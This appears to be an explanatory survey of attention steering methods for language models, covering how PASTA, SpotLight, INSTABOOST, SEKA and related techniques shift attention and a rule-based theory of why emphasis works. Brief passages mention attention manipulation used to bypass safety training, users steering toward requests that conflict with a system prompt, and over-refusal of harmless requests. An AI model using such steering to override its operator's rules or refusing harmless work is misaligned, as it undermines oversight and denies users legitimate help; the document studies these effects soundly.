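# Post-hoc attention steering in large language models: effects on reasoning and safety

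## Attention, emphasis and refusal in a language model

Attention steering techniques make a trained language model give more weight to a chosen part of its input while it generates text. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it to the end of the prompt. Steering alters an intermediate step of this calculation, in which the model combines information from different places in the text, without changing the prompt or the trained network. Researchers developed it mainly to get models to follow instructions. Its effects on reasoning and on the refusal of harmful requests are less settled.

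A language model can answer as if an instruction or fact stated plainly in the prompt were absent. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) attribute this to long background text, complicated instructions, and facts that contradict what the model learned in training. In one of their tests, the prompt states that something used to be true but that something else is true now (Kevin Garnett was a basketball player, but is currently a baseball player), then asks about it. LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases, not much better than chance.

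Larger models have a similar problem. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) cite tests of 18 frontier models whose performance fell well before the input reached its maximum length. This can also affect safety, because developers write many of their rules into the prompt. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) point out that long or conflicting context can lead a model to break rules about refusal, privacy and tool use.

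### How attention works

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Attention adds to each token's vector a mix of information from the tokens before it. Each layer runs many attention computations in parallel, called attention heads. LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the small models in Dangal and Shakya's experiments, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, or 512 heads in all.

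Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for matching: the better one token's query lines up with another token's key, the more the first token draws from the second. The value is the material that it draws. In matrix form,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. The product $QK^\top$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a range that suits training, and the results are the attention logits. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives the attention weights. They are positive, and for any one token they sum to one.

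Suppose the prompt is "Answer in French", and in some head the current token has attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 for those three words (ignoring its attention to itself). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the three words' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so "French", the word that specifies the language, gets only 9% of the total weight.

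Adding 2 to the logit of "French" alone changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. "Answer" loses more than a third of its weight even though its logit did not change, because the weights must sum to one. Emphasizing some text therefore always takes weight from other text. Researchers call it over-focus when the highlighted text takes too much weight from other text that the answer needs.

The attention mass on a span of text, such as an instruction, is the sum of the attention weights on that span. In the example, the mass on "in French" rises from 0.33 to 0.58. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tracks the mass on the first position in real models. Its illustrative value for an untreated model is near 0.5, about eighty times the 1/160 that an even split would give that position in a text of 160 tokens.

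The first token usually carries little information, and often it only marks the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this token can receive the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A common explanation is that each head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, the surplus attention collects on a few tokens where it has little effect. High attention to a piece of text therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is using that text.

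### What steering changes, and what the alternatives change

"Inference time" is when a finished model generates text, as opposed to when its developers train it. "Post-hoc" means after training. Zhang and colleagues, whose Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach (PASTA) gave the field its name, use the term for a method that does not update the model's weights. These weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training. Steering leaves them fixed and changes the attention weights, which the model computes anew for every token.

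There are at least four ways to fix a model that keeps replying in English when the prompt asks for French.

- **Prompting** changes the text. The user repeats the instruction, moves it to the end or writes it in capitals.
- **Fine-tuning** changes the parameters. The developer trains the model further on French answers, and the change persists for every later prompt.
- **Activation steering** changes the model's internal vectors while it runs, typically by adding a vector that separates French text from English text. It pushes towards French whether or not the prompt mentions French.
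- **Attention steering** changes how much the words "in French" count when the model draws on its prompt. There has to be such an instruction in the prompt, or there is nothing to emphasise.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes activation steering, which targets broad attributes such as style, from attention steering, which targets particular tokens.

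Putting asterisks around an important instruction in a prompt can make a model less likely to follow it, so this kind of prompting may not replace attention steering. Zhang and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7B. Given a plain instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the model produced valid JSON 60% of the time. With asterisks around the instruction, it did so less than 19% of the time. A newer model would probably handle asterisks better, but the result shows that emphasizing text in a prompt is different from emphasizing it in the attention weights.

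The boundary between activation steering and attention steering is not always clear. Li and colleagues edit the key vectors of the highlighted tokens before the head computes attention. Keys are internal activations, so by location this is activation steering. But the edit is algebraically the same as adding a term to the attention logits, and *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), which sorts methods by where they intervene, groups it with the attention methods. Such interventions require access to the model's internals, as the same paper notes, so someone who uses a chatbot through a website can only prompt it.

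### Where refusals come from

Refusals, in which a model declines to answer a request, come mainly from safety training and the system prompt. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning that changes the model's parameters by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. The system prompt is text that a service's operator places before the user's messages. It may contain a rule such as "do not give medical advice", which the model processes as tokens in its context, like any others.

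A model can refuse too much or too little. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful request. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a process on a computer because of the word "kill". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Measuring only one of the two makes little sense, because a model that refused everything would be immune to jailbreaks but useless.

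Attention steering can act on a refusal in different ways depending on whether the refusal comes from a system prompt rule or from safety training. A system prompt rule is a span of text, so steering can directly raise the attention mass on it. Safety training provides no such span, so steering can influence the resulting refusals only through the request, by changing how strongly the tokens that make it harmful or innocent affect the model.

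Attention steering could affect both reasoning and refusal because attention is the only place in a standard transformer where information passes from one token to another. The model relies on it to fetch a number from the question when solving an arithmetic problem, and to fetch the rule or the dangerous part of the request when refusing. Raising the attention mass on the question might therefore help with attention drift, the loss of attention to the question or plan as a chain of reasoning grows longer, which *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) targets. But this lowers the mass elsewhere, possibly on the system prompt. Emphasizing a refusal rule carries the opposite risk, that the model misses details showing a request to be harmless. The size of these effects in practice can't be inferred from this reasoning. It is at least plausible that they can run both ways,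 since Guardieiro and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated attention to bypass safety training, and other work that used it to detect attacks.

### Do attention weights explain what a model does?

All of this assumes that attention weights matter for the output, which several researchers debated in 2019. At the time, researchers commonly displayed a model's attention weights as a heatmap over the input and presented the highlighted words as the reason for its answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice, mostly on recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) with a single attention layer on top.

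Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction responds to small changes in that word. On film reviews the rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then tested whether changing the weights changed the prediction. In one negative review, the trained model attended to the word "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when they substituted weights that attended to "was". Randomly shuffling that review's weights moved the output by a median of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. There were exceptions, such as when the model had found evidence of diabetes in a hospital record. That evidence usually depends on a few indicative words, and altering the attention weights did change the prediction.

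Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted attention weights from trained text classifiers. Deleting the largest weight usually had a larger effect than deleting a random one. But in 84 to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the classifier's decision. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of how important each part of the input is to the model.

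Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They mainly objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights swapped in by hand, separately for each example, don't amount to a rival explanation of that network. They also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. On one news dataset, a model with uniform weights scored 0.960 and one with learned weights scored 0.964, so it is unsurprising that scrambling the weights does no damage there. They did manage to train whole models that made the same predictions with different attention, but the resulting weights were mostly poor guides for a second, simpler classifier. On film reviews, that classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the substitutes.

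Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim that attention heatmaps are faithful to what a model computes. An explanation can be plausible, meaning it makes sense to a human reader, without being faithful. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reached a compromise that still looks sound: attention weights track importance when the prediction depends on those weights.

Finding out whether an attention weight affects a model's answer requires an intervention. A heatmap shows only that the weight was high when the model gave the answer, and the weight may be a by-product. If a researcher changes the weight, holds everything else fixed and the answer changes, then the weight was part of the cause. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for looking inside language models, calls this kind of test the gold standard for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. However,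 Kadem and Zheng (2026) observe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one shows nothing, and that an intervention may push a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation.

Attention steering is an intervention of this kind, and it can help even though scrambling the attention weights in the 2019 experiments could leave the answer unchanged. The difference is probably due in large part to the kind of model. In a recurrent network, each word's vector already contains traces of the whole sentence before attention is applied, so it matters less which word the attention picks. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, since the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that does not mix the words. The outputs in those experiments were also mostly yes-or-no labels, whereas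 a language model uses attention in every layer and writes open-ended text.

The doubt remains for language models. Dangal and Shakya added a bias to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model carry context forward. At the strongest setting, average attention on these tokens rose by 16 to 24% in the two models they give figures for. Prediction did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In a third model, gains at short distances cancelled losses at longer ones. In a fourth, prediction got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. The models were small and had no instruction training. The shift was also mild. The bias at the strongest setting was 2, the same value that raised the attention weight of "French" from 0.09 to 0.42 in the example above. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the change in attention only between tokens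 five positions apart.

They argue that steering failed because extra attention to an existing token only delivers more of what its vector already contains, while a new token gives the network another position at which to compute something. New commas they inserted at clause boundaries did better than random words inserted elsewhere. Their explanation seems more useful than the failure itself because it suggests that steering should work when the highlighted tokens contain something needed for the answer, as instructions do and commas mostly do not.

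## How the methods shift attention

Dangal and Shakya steered attention by adding a number to the attention logits of chosen tokens. Three methods for emphasising an instruction, PASTA, SpotLight and INSTABOOST (Instruction Attention Boosting), do the same thing or something algebraically equivalent. They differ in how large the change is, which attention heads it applies to, and whether its size depends on how much attention the instruction already receives.

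### PASTA and its choice of heads

PASTA, a method from Zhang and colleagues, takes a prompt and a span that the user has marked. The span doesn't have to be continuous. PASTA applies the following procedure in each head that it steers.

1. The model computes the head's attention weights as usual.
2. PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside the span by a small number $\alpha$, which is 0.01 in their experiments.
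3. It divides all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to one again.
4. The head mixes the value vectors with the new weights, and the rest of the model runs as before.

If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $G$ is the marked span, the new weights are

$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j\in G\\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j\notin G\end{cases}\qquad C_i=\sum_{j\in G}A_{ij}+\alpha\sum_{j\notin G}A_{ij}$$

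In the "Answer in French" example, the weights start at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the user marks only "French", PASTA changes them to about 0.07, 0.02 and 0.91.

Dividing the attention on tokens outside the span by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the attention on tokens inside it by 100. Zhang and colleagues chose to divide because it is more numerically stable. They advise against setting $\alpha$ to zero, which would remove all text outside the span from the steered heads' attention.

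They also considered adding a constant to the weights of the marked tokens, but rejected it because a large constant makes those weights nearly equal. If a head gives "in" a weight of 0.24 and "French" 0.09, adding 1 to each reduces the ratio between them from about 2.7 to 1.1. Multiplying both weights by the same constant preserves the ratio. The objection doesn't apply to adding a constant to the attention logits, because that multiplies the resulting weights.

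PASTA steers only some attention heads because Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they steered all of them, though later researchers dispute this finding. They choose the heads through head profiling, in which they steer one head at a time and score the model on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks. They then rank the heads for each task and keep those in the top $k$ of every ranking.

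LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads and was profiled on four tasks. The number of heads ranked in the top $k$ on all four was 25, 53 and 86 for $k$ = 300, 400 and 500. If the four rankings were unrelated, chance would produce about 8, 24 and 58. A head's usefulness therefore partly carries over from one task to another, but at $k=500$ chance alone could account for two thirds of the selection. Three of the four tasks also use the same collection of biographies, which probably makes their rankings more alike than those of unrelated tasks.

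Profiling takes a lot of compute. Steering each of 1,024 heads on 4,000 examples requires about 4.1 million runs of the model, and Guardieiro and colleagues point out that trying several values of $\alpha$ multiplies that number. Zhang and colleagues consider profiling necessary only once per model, since they designed the resulting set of heads to work on tasks outside the profiling data.

### SpotLight and INSTABOOST

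Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, are less optimistic about reusing a profile and think users must repeat the search for new models, tasks or instructions. They also object to PASTA's fixed factor, which is equally strong whether a head already attends to the instruction or barely does. Their method, SpotLight, first measures how much attention the instruction already receives. It works in every head of every layer, separately for each token $i$ attending to earlier text.

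1. SpotLight measures the span's current attention mass, $\psi_{\text{current}}$.
2. If this is at or above a target $\psi_{\text{target}}$, it changes nothing.
3. If it is below the target, SpotLight adds the same bias to the attention logit of every token in the span:

$$L'_{ij}=L_{ij}+\log\left(\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_{\text{current}}(i)}\right)\quad\text{for } j \text{ in the span}$$

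4. It then computes the softmax again with the new logits.

Venkateswaran and Contractor use a target of 0.1 for all models and tasks. If the span starts with a mass of 0.05, the bias is $\log 2$, which doubles the span's share before the softmax brings the total back to one. That last step pulls the mass slightly below the target. Their derivation gives the exact result:

$$\psi_{\text{new}}=\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1+\psi_{\text{target}}-\psi_{\text{current}}}$$

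For a starting mass of 0.05 and a target of 0.1, the resulting mass is $0.1/1.05$, or about 0.095. The shortfall grows with the target, so a target of 0.4 from the same start gives only 0.30. Guardieiro and colleagues say SpotLight ensures that the instruction gets at least the target mass, but by this formula a head that starts below the target always stays below it.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried scaling the finished attention weights directly to match the target. This version performed much worse as the target rose, which they attribute to disruption of the softmax distribution's structure. That explanation is doubtful, because scaling a group of weights and renormalising them is the same operation as adding a constant to their logits, as PASTA shows. The two versions may instead have differed in how strongly they steered, since one aims to reach the target exactly and the other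 falls short of it, or in whether the weights still summed to one.

INSTABOOST drops both the profiling and the measurement. Guardieiro and colleagues put the instruction in front of the user's query and add a constant $B$ to the attention logits of the instruction's tokens, in every head of every layer:

$$S'_{ij}=\begin{cases}S_{ij}+B & \text{if } j \text{ is in the instruction}\\ S_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

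Here $S_{ij}$ is the attention logit before steering. They usually state the strength as a multiplier, $M=e^B$, and tried multipliers from 1 to 20, so $B$ ranged from 0 to about 3.

INSTABOOST still needs some example prompts to choose its multiplier. Guardieiro and colleagues used a separate set of examples and chose the multiplier with the highest success rate among those that kept the text reasonably fluent. Without the fluency requirement, a strong multiplier could score well on following an instruction while producing bad text.

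### How far each method moves attention

Odds make the three methods easy to compare. If a span has attention mass $m$, its odds are $m/(1-m)$, the attention on the span divided by the attention on everything else. Suppose that a method multiplies the span's weights by $r$ and then renormalises. The new mass is

$$m'=\frac{rm}{rm+(1-m)}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=r\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

All three methods multiply the odds by a factor $r$ and differ only in its value. PASTA uses $r=1/\alpha=100$ in the heads it steers, SpotLight uses $r=\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi_{\text{current}}$, and INSTABOOST uses $r=e^B$.

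A span that receives 0.05 of the attention has odds of 1 to 19 relative to the rest of the text. PASTA raises the odds to 100 to 19, which gives the span 0.84 of the attention. INSTABOOST with a multiplier of 10 raises them to 10 to 19, or 0.34, and SpotLight with a target of 0.1 raises them to 2 to 19, or 0.095. The rest of the text's share falls from 0.95 to 0.16 under PASTA, but only to about 0.90 under SpotLight.

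The ranking changes with the starting mass:

| Mass before steering | PASTA, in a steered head | SpotLight, target 0.1 | INSTABOOST, multiplier 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.095 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 (unchanged) | 0.81 |

SpotLight applies the largest factor to the heads that attend least to the span. A head with an attention mass of 0.001 on the span gets a factor of 100, the same as PASTA's. INSTABOOST barely changes such a head, which Guardieiro and colleagues give as one reason their method doesn't need head selection. When a head already gives the span 30% of its attention, SpotLight leaves it unchanged, while INSTABOOST takes most of the remaining attention away from the other text.

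These figures describe one head at one step. PASTA's effect on the whole model is smaller than the table implies, because it leaves most heads unsteered. If 75 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads go from 0.05 to 0.84 and the others stay at 0.05, the average mass rises only to about 0.11. INSTABOOST, which steers every head, would raise the average to 0.34. This comparison is simplified, since heads start at different values and a change in one layer alters what the next layer receives. Even so, "stronger steering" can mean a large change in a few heads or a moderate one in all of them.

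All three methods preserve the ratio of attention between any two tokens inside the marked span. If a head gives "Answer" seven times as much weight as "French" and the user marks the whole instruction, "Answer" still gets seven times as much after steering. This could matter when the span contains the first token of the prompt, which often attracts a large share of attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Much of the extra attention would then go to that token instead of the instruction. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) adds an INSTABOOST-style constant to parts of a camera image but excludes the first four positions, because earlier research found that disturbing these tokens can destabilise a model's output.

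### Changing the output instead of the attention

Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), which Tian and Zhang introduced in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024), emphasises a span without editing attention weights. According to Li and colleagues, who compared SPA with their own method, it changes the output logits, the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary after its last layer. A softmax then turns these scores into the probabilities of the next token.

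Output logits score candidates for the next token, whereas attention logits score matches between tokens already in the text. The two are easy to confuse because both go through a softmax.

A program can emphasise a span of text using only the model's output logits. For example, it could run the model once with the words "in French" visible and once with them hidden. If the logit for "Bonjour" is 2 higher when the words are visible, that difference estimates their influence, and the program could add another 2 to amplify it.

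SPA is attention steering only in a loose sense. Like PASTA, it takes a prompt with a marked span and aims to give that span more influence on the output. But PASTA changes what the later layers compute, while SPA only adjusts the output logits after the model has produced them. If SPA improves an answer, this is evidence that the span should have had more influence, but not that higher attention weights would have had the same effect. The same caution applies to ATAR, the method in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, which builds on SPA.

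### Choosing the span automatically

Someone has to mark the span, which is easy when it is a fixed instruction in a system prompt but hard when it is the one useful sentence in a long document.

AutoPASTA has the model itself identify the key information in the context, then steers attention towards it as PASTA does. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) report an average improvement of 7.95% on questions about supplied documents for Llama3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the original PASTA experiments. However, if the model misunderstands the question, it may pick the wrong sentence, and steering would then reinforce the mistake.

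Prasad and colleagues use a separate program to choose the span. An object detector finds the car ahead in the camera image, and their software works out which image tokens cover it. They then add a bias to the driving model's attention on those tokens. This avoids relying on the model to correct its own attention, but it requires a detector for whatever matters in the task.

LLMSteer picks important tokens without using the question. In their 2024 workshop paper, *LLMSTEER*, Gu, Yao and colleagues assume that a token deserves emphasis if it attracts a lot of attention on two separate readings of a document.

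1. LLMSteer runs the document through the model twice, each time after a differently worded instruction to answer from the passages provided.
2. In each layer, it adds up the attention that each token receives from all the others, across all heads, and lists the top $k$ tokens.
3. It selects the tokens that are on both lists.
4. It multiplies the attention weights on the selected tokens by a fixed factor.

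The published algorithm does not rescale the attention weights to sum to one. With a factor of 2, a group of tokens with a total weight of 0.05 would rise to 0.10, and the sum of all weights would become 1.05. The group's odds still double, but the other tokens keep their original weights, and the head's output becomes somewhat larger than the model produced in training.

The selection rule also favours tokens near the start of the document. A token can receive attention only from itself and later tokens, so early tokens have more chances to accumulate it, and the first token often receives a lot anyway. Gu and colleagues describe no correction for this. LLMSteer may therefore emphasise some tokens because of their position rather than their content.

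### Why editing attention is slow

For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, each attention head computes a weight for about 19 million pairs of tokens, though about half of these weights are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, processes the tokens in small blocks, keeps running totals for the softmax, and saves only the resulting mix of value vectors. It never stores the full table of weights, which saves memory and also time, because moving a large table in and out of memory is slow.

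PASTA multiplies some of the finished attention weights, but FlashAttention never stores them all at once, so a program that uses PASTA has to fall back on a slower calculation. Li and colleagues measured the overhead on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 prompts that averaged 4,362 tokens. The table includes their own methods, SEKA and AdaSEKA.

| Method | Time per prompt | Peak memory, ten prompts at once |
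|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 s | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 s | 50.8 GB |
| SPA | 5.87 s | does not support batches |
| SEKA | 0.58 s | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 s | 43.2 GB |

PASTA nearly tripled the running time and almost doubled memory use. SPA was the slowest, which Li and colleagues attribute to the fact that it cannot process several prompts together. For a single prompt, SPA needed only 1 GB more memory than the unsteered model.

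SpotLight slowed models less in tests by its designers, Venkateswaran and Contractor, but the figures aren't comparable because these tests used shorter prompts and no batching. They found that average response times rose by 3 to 33% across four datasets and two models with 8 billion parameters. They also say that SpotLight needs access to the attention calculation, which rules out some caching techniques and increases memory use.

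The conflict with FlashAttention is harder to resolve for SpotLight than for INSTABOOST or PASTA. INSTABOOST's constant is known before the calculation starts, so software can add it through the attention mask, a set of numbers that many implementations already add to the attention logits to stop tokens attending to later ones. PASTA's factor is also fixed. Guardieiro and colleagues show that applying it is equivalent to adding $\log\alpha$, about −4.6, to the logits outside the span, so in principle the mask could be used for PASTA too. SpotLight's bias depends on the current attention mass, which must be computed first.

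A method that is compatible in principle may still have little effect on the model in practice. Prasad and colleagues tested an additive bias on Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes a short explanation of the scene and then plans a path. In 50 simulated lane changes, the strongest bias moved the planned path by an average of 17 cm, but the written explanation never changed.

A log of every attention call showed that the part of the system that writes the explanation used a fused attention routine with no mask, so the steering code had nothing to edit and left the inputs unchanged. Without the log, the lack of effect could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model's reasoning was robust to steering. An experiment in which attention steering has no effect is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the researchers check that the attention weights changed.

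### Editing the keys in advance

Li and colleagues' method, Spectral Editing Key Amplification (SEKA), edits keys instead of the attention table. FlashAttention can then run normally on the edited keys.

SEKA first identifies which directions in the key vectors correspond to relevance. Li and colleagues write synthetic prompts in three versions: a passage alone, the passage with a question it answers, and the passage with an irrelevant question. They record the keys of the same tokens in each version, then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in which two sets of vectors vary together.

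From the comparison between the passage alone and the relevant question they keep the strongest directions, which define a projection $P^+$. A projection is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying along chosen directions and removes the rest. From the comparison with the irrelevant question they keep the weakest directions, which define $P^-$. When the model runs, each highlighted key $k$ becomes

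$$k'=k+\frac{g^+P^+k+g^-P^-k}{2}$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the steering strength.

This edit adds a term to the attention logit that depends on the query, whereas INSTABOOST adds a constant. For a key of $(2,1)$, one projection that keeps only the first coordinate, and a gain of 0.5, the edited key is $(3,1)$. Before division by $\sqrt{d}$, the edit raises the score for a query of $(1,1)$ from 3 to 4 and lowers the score for a query of $(-1,1)$ from −1 to −2. Because the same edit can raise attention from one token and lower it from another, SEKA has no single multiplier for the odds. It relies on having learned directions that the right queries share.

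SEKA also edits only certain heads, but it finds them without steering each one. Li and colleagues measure how far the keys move in each head when the question changes from irrelevant to relevant, and edit only heads where the average distance exceeds a threshold. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 288 sets of keys and values, a threshold of 0.16 selects 58 of them and 0.18 selects 31. They still have to tune the threshold on example prompts.

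AdaSEKA, the adaptive version, needs less tuning. It stores projections learned from four datasets and blends them according to how well each matches the query vector of the prompt's last token. A prompt about a changed fact can therefore get a different mix from one that asks for rewritten pronouns. AdaSEKA also takes extra time and memory, as shown in the table above.

### Steering a document once for many questions

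LLMSteer reduces a different part of the computation. Many services answer multiple questions about the same document, and they avoid repeating work by storing the keys and values the model computed for it. Gu and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.04 seconds to process a 5,000-token context on their hardware, but only 0.039 seconds to process a new question when the keys and values were already stored.

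AutoPASTA loses much of this saving. It calls the model once to find the sentence most relevant to the question and again to answer with steering. Because that sentence depends on the question, and steering attention in one layer changes the token vectors that enter the next, the model has to compute new keys and values for the document for each question. LLMSteer chooses which tokens to emphasize based on the document alone, so it can reuse one steered set of keys and values for every later question.

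Gu and colleagues measured delays for LLMSteer that were 1.4 to 4.8 times shorter than AutoPASTA's, using their own implementation of AutoPASTA because the original code wasn't yet public. LLMSteer still edits attention weights directly, so it hasn't solved the problem with FlashAttention, which they leave to future work. It does most of the computation before anyone asks a question, which helps only if people ask several questions about the same text.

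### What access each method needs

| Method | What it must read or change | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Attention weights in selected heads | Head profiling on labelled examples |
| SpotLight | Attention weights and logits in all heads | A target mass |
| INSTABOOST | Attention logits in all heads | A multiplier, tuned on examples |
| SPA | Output logits | A steering strength |
| SEKA | Key vectors in selected heads | Learned projections, a threshold and gains |
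| LLMSteer | Attention weights and stored keys and values | Two readings of each document and a search over layers and heads |

Zhang and colleagues point out that PASTA doesn't need the model's parameters or the outputs of its feed-forward networks. A company could therefore run the steering on its own servers without giving customers the model. Customers would send only the prompt and the positions of the words they want emphasized.

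The tests described here all used models with public weights, which let researchers change the attention calculation. Prasad and colleagues ran their driving experiment on simulated scenes, and they do not claim that steering improved driving.

Access also determines who chooses the span. On a company's server, the operator can emphasise its own system prompt and keep users from emphasising anything else. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose a different span, including a user request that conflicts with the system prompt.

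## The theory of why emphasis works and when it backfires

In the paper introducing INSTABOOST, Guardieiro and colleagues offer an explanation for why raising an instruction's share of the attention would make a model follow it. In their account, text supplies rules, and attention determines how much each rule contributes to the model's next step. Steering gives the instruction's rules more weight against competing rules from the rest of the prompt. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) had already used this account to study why models break rules stated in a prompt.

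### How attention can apply rules

A rule in this framework has the form "if P and Q, then R", where each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false. Logicians call this propositional Horn logic. Xue and colleagues illustrate it with recipes from the video game Minecraft: a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. A player with a sheep and a log gets wool and a stick in the first step, string in the second and the fishing rod in the third. The proof state is the set of facts known after each step.

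A model reasoning from rules can lose a fact it already had, add a fact that no rule supports, or fail to apply a rule whose conditions hold. Xue and colleagues prove that a model reasons exactly as the rules require if it avoids all three errors at every step.

They also show that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this reasoning. Each rule and each earlier proof state occupies one position in the input.

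1. The head compares each rule's conditions with the current facts. A rule whose conditions hold is "applicable" and gets an attention logit of 0. Any other rule gets $-\lambda$ or less, where $\lambda$ is a large number.
2. The softmax splits nearly all the attention equally among the applicable rules.
3. The head adds up the conclusions of these rules, each multiplied by its attention weight and by a fixed scale $\mu$. The layer adds the total to the current facts.
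4. The feed-forward network rounds the result. Values up to 1/3 become 0 (false), and values from 2/3 become 1 (true).

The scale $\mu$ compensates for attention being split among rules. If ten rules apply, each gets a tenth of the attention, so with $\mu=10$ each contributes 1 to its conclusion.

### Boosting the instruction's rules

Guardieiro and colleagues divide the applicable rules into $m$ rules from the instruction and $k$ competing rules from everything else, including the user's text and the model's own earlier steps. INSTABOOST multiplies the attention on each instruction rule by $M$ before the softmax normalises it. Their first result splits the next state, before rounding, into separate contributions:

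$$\tilde{s}_{t+1}=s_t+\frac{\mu M}{mM+k}\sum_{\text{instruction}}\beta_i+\frac{\mu}{mM+k}\sum_{\text{competing}}\beta_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $s_t$ is the current proof state, each $\beta$ is the conclusion of one applicable rule, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error from attention to inapplicable rules. Each instruction rule counts $M$ times as much as each competing rule.

With two instruction rules, eight competing rules and a multiplier of 10, steering raises the instruction's share of attention from 2/10, or 0.20, to 20/28, or about 0.71.

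The second result concerns how strong a competing influence must be to override correct reasoning. Call its strength $\kappa$, on a scale where an ordinary rule has strength 1. To erase a known fact, it has to pull a value from 1 down to 1/3, and to insert a false fact it has to push a value from 0 up to 2/3. Either way it must move the value by 2/3, so, ignoring the small error,

$$\kappa\geq\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{mM+k}{\mu}$$

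Steering therefore multiplies the required strength by $(mM+k)/(m+k)$. In the example this is $(20+8)/10=2.8$.

When the competing text tries to cancel an instruction rule, the bound becomes $\kappa\geq M-\frac{1}{3}(mM+k)/\mu$. Of the three failures, this is probably the closest to a user talking a model out of its instructions. With $\mu=10$ and a single instruction rule supporting the conclusion, the required strength in the example rises from 0.67 to 9.1, an almost fourteenfold increase. The gain is larger here because steering strengthens the rule under attack as well as weakening the competing text.

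A long prompt changes these figures considerably. The table compares the example with a case in which 98 rules compete with the same two instruction rules.

| | 8 competing rules | 98 competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction's share of attention | 0.20 → 0.71 | 0.02 → 0.17 |
| Weight of one instruction rule | 0.10 → 0.36 | 0.010 → 0.085 |
| Weight of one competing rule | 0.10 → 0.036 | 0.010 → 0.0085 |
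| Growth in strength needed to erase or insert a fact | 2.8 times | 1.18 times |

With 98 competitors, steering gives almost no protection against erased or inserted facts, but it still makes each instruction rule count 8.5 times as much. With $\mu=10$, that raises a rule's contribution from 0.10, which rounds to false, to 0.85, which rounds to true. The theory therefore predicts that emphasis can restore an instruction's effect in a long prompt even where it does little to prevent other errors. The number of competitors also grows as the model writes, because every step adds another proof state to the input. Guardieiro and colleagues note that a long output can shrink the gain towards 1 even if the user supplies no rules.

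### When harmless context stops counting

Much of the competing text is harmless and necessary, such as the details of the user's question. The third result gives a condition under which every harmless rule still has its proper effect:

$$\frac{\mu}{mM+k}\geq\frac{2}{3}+\varepsilon$$

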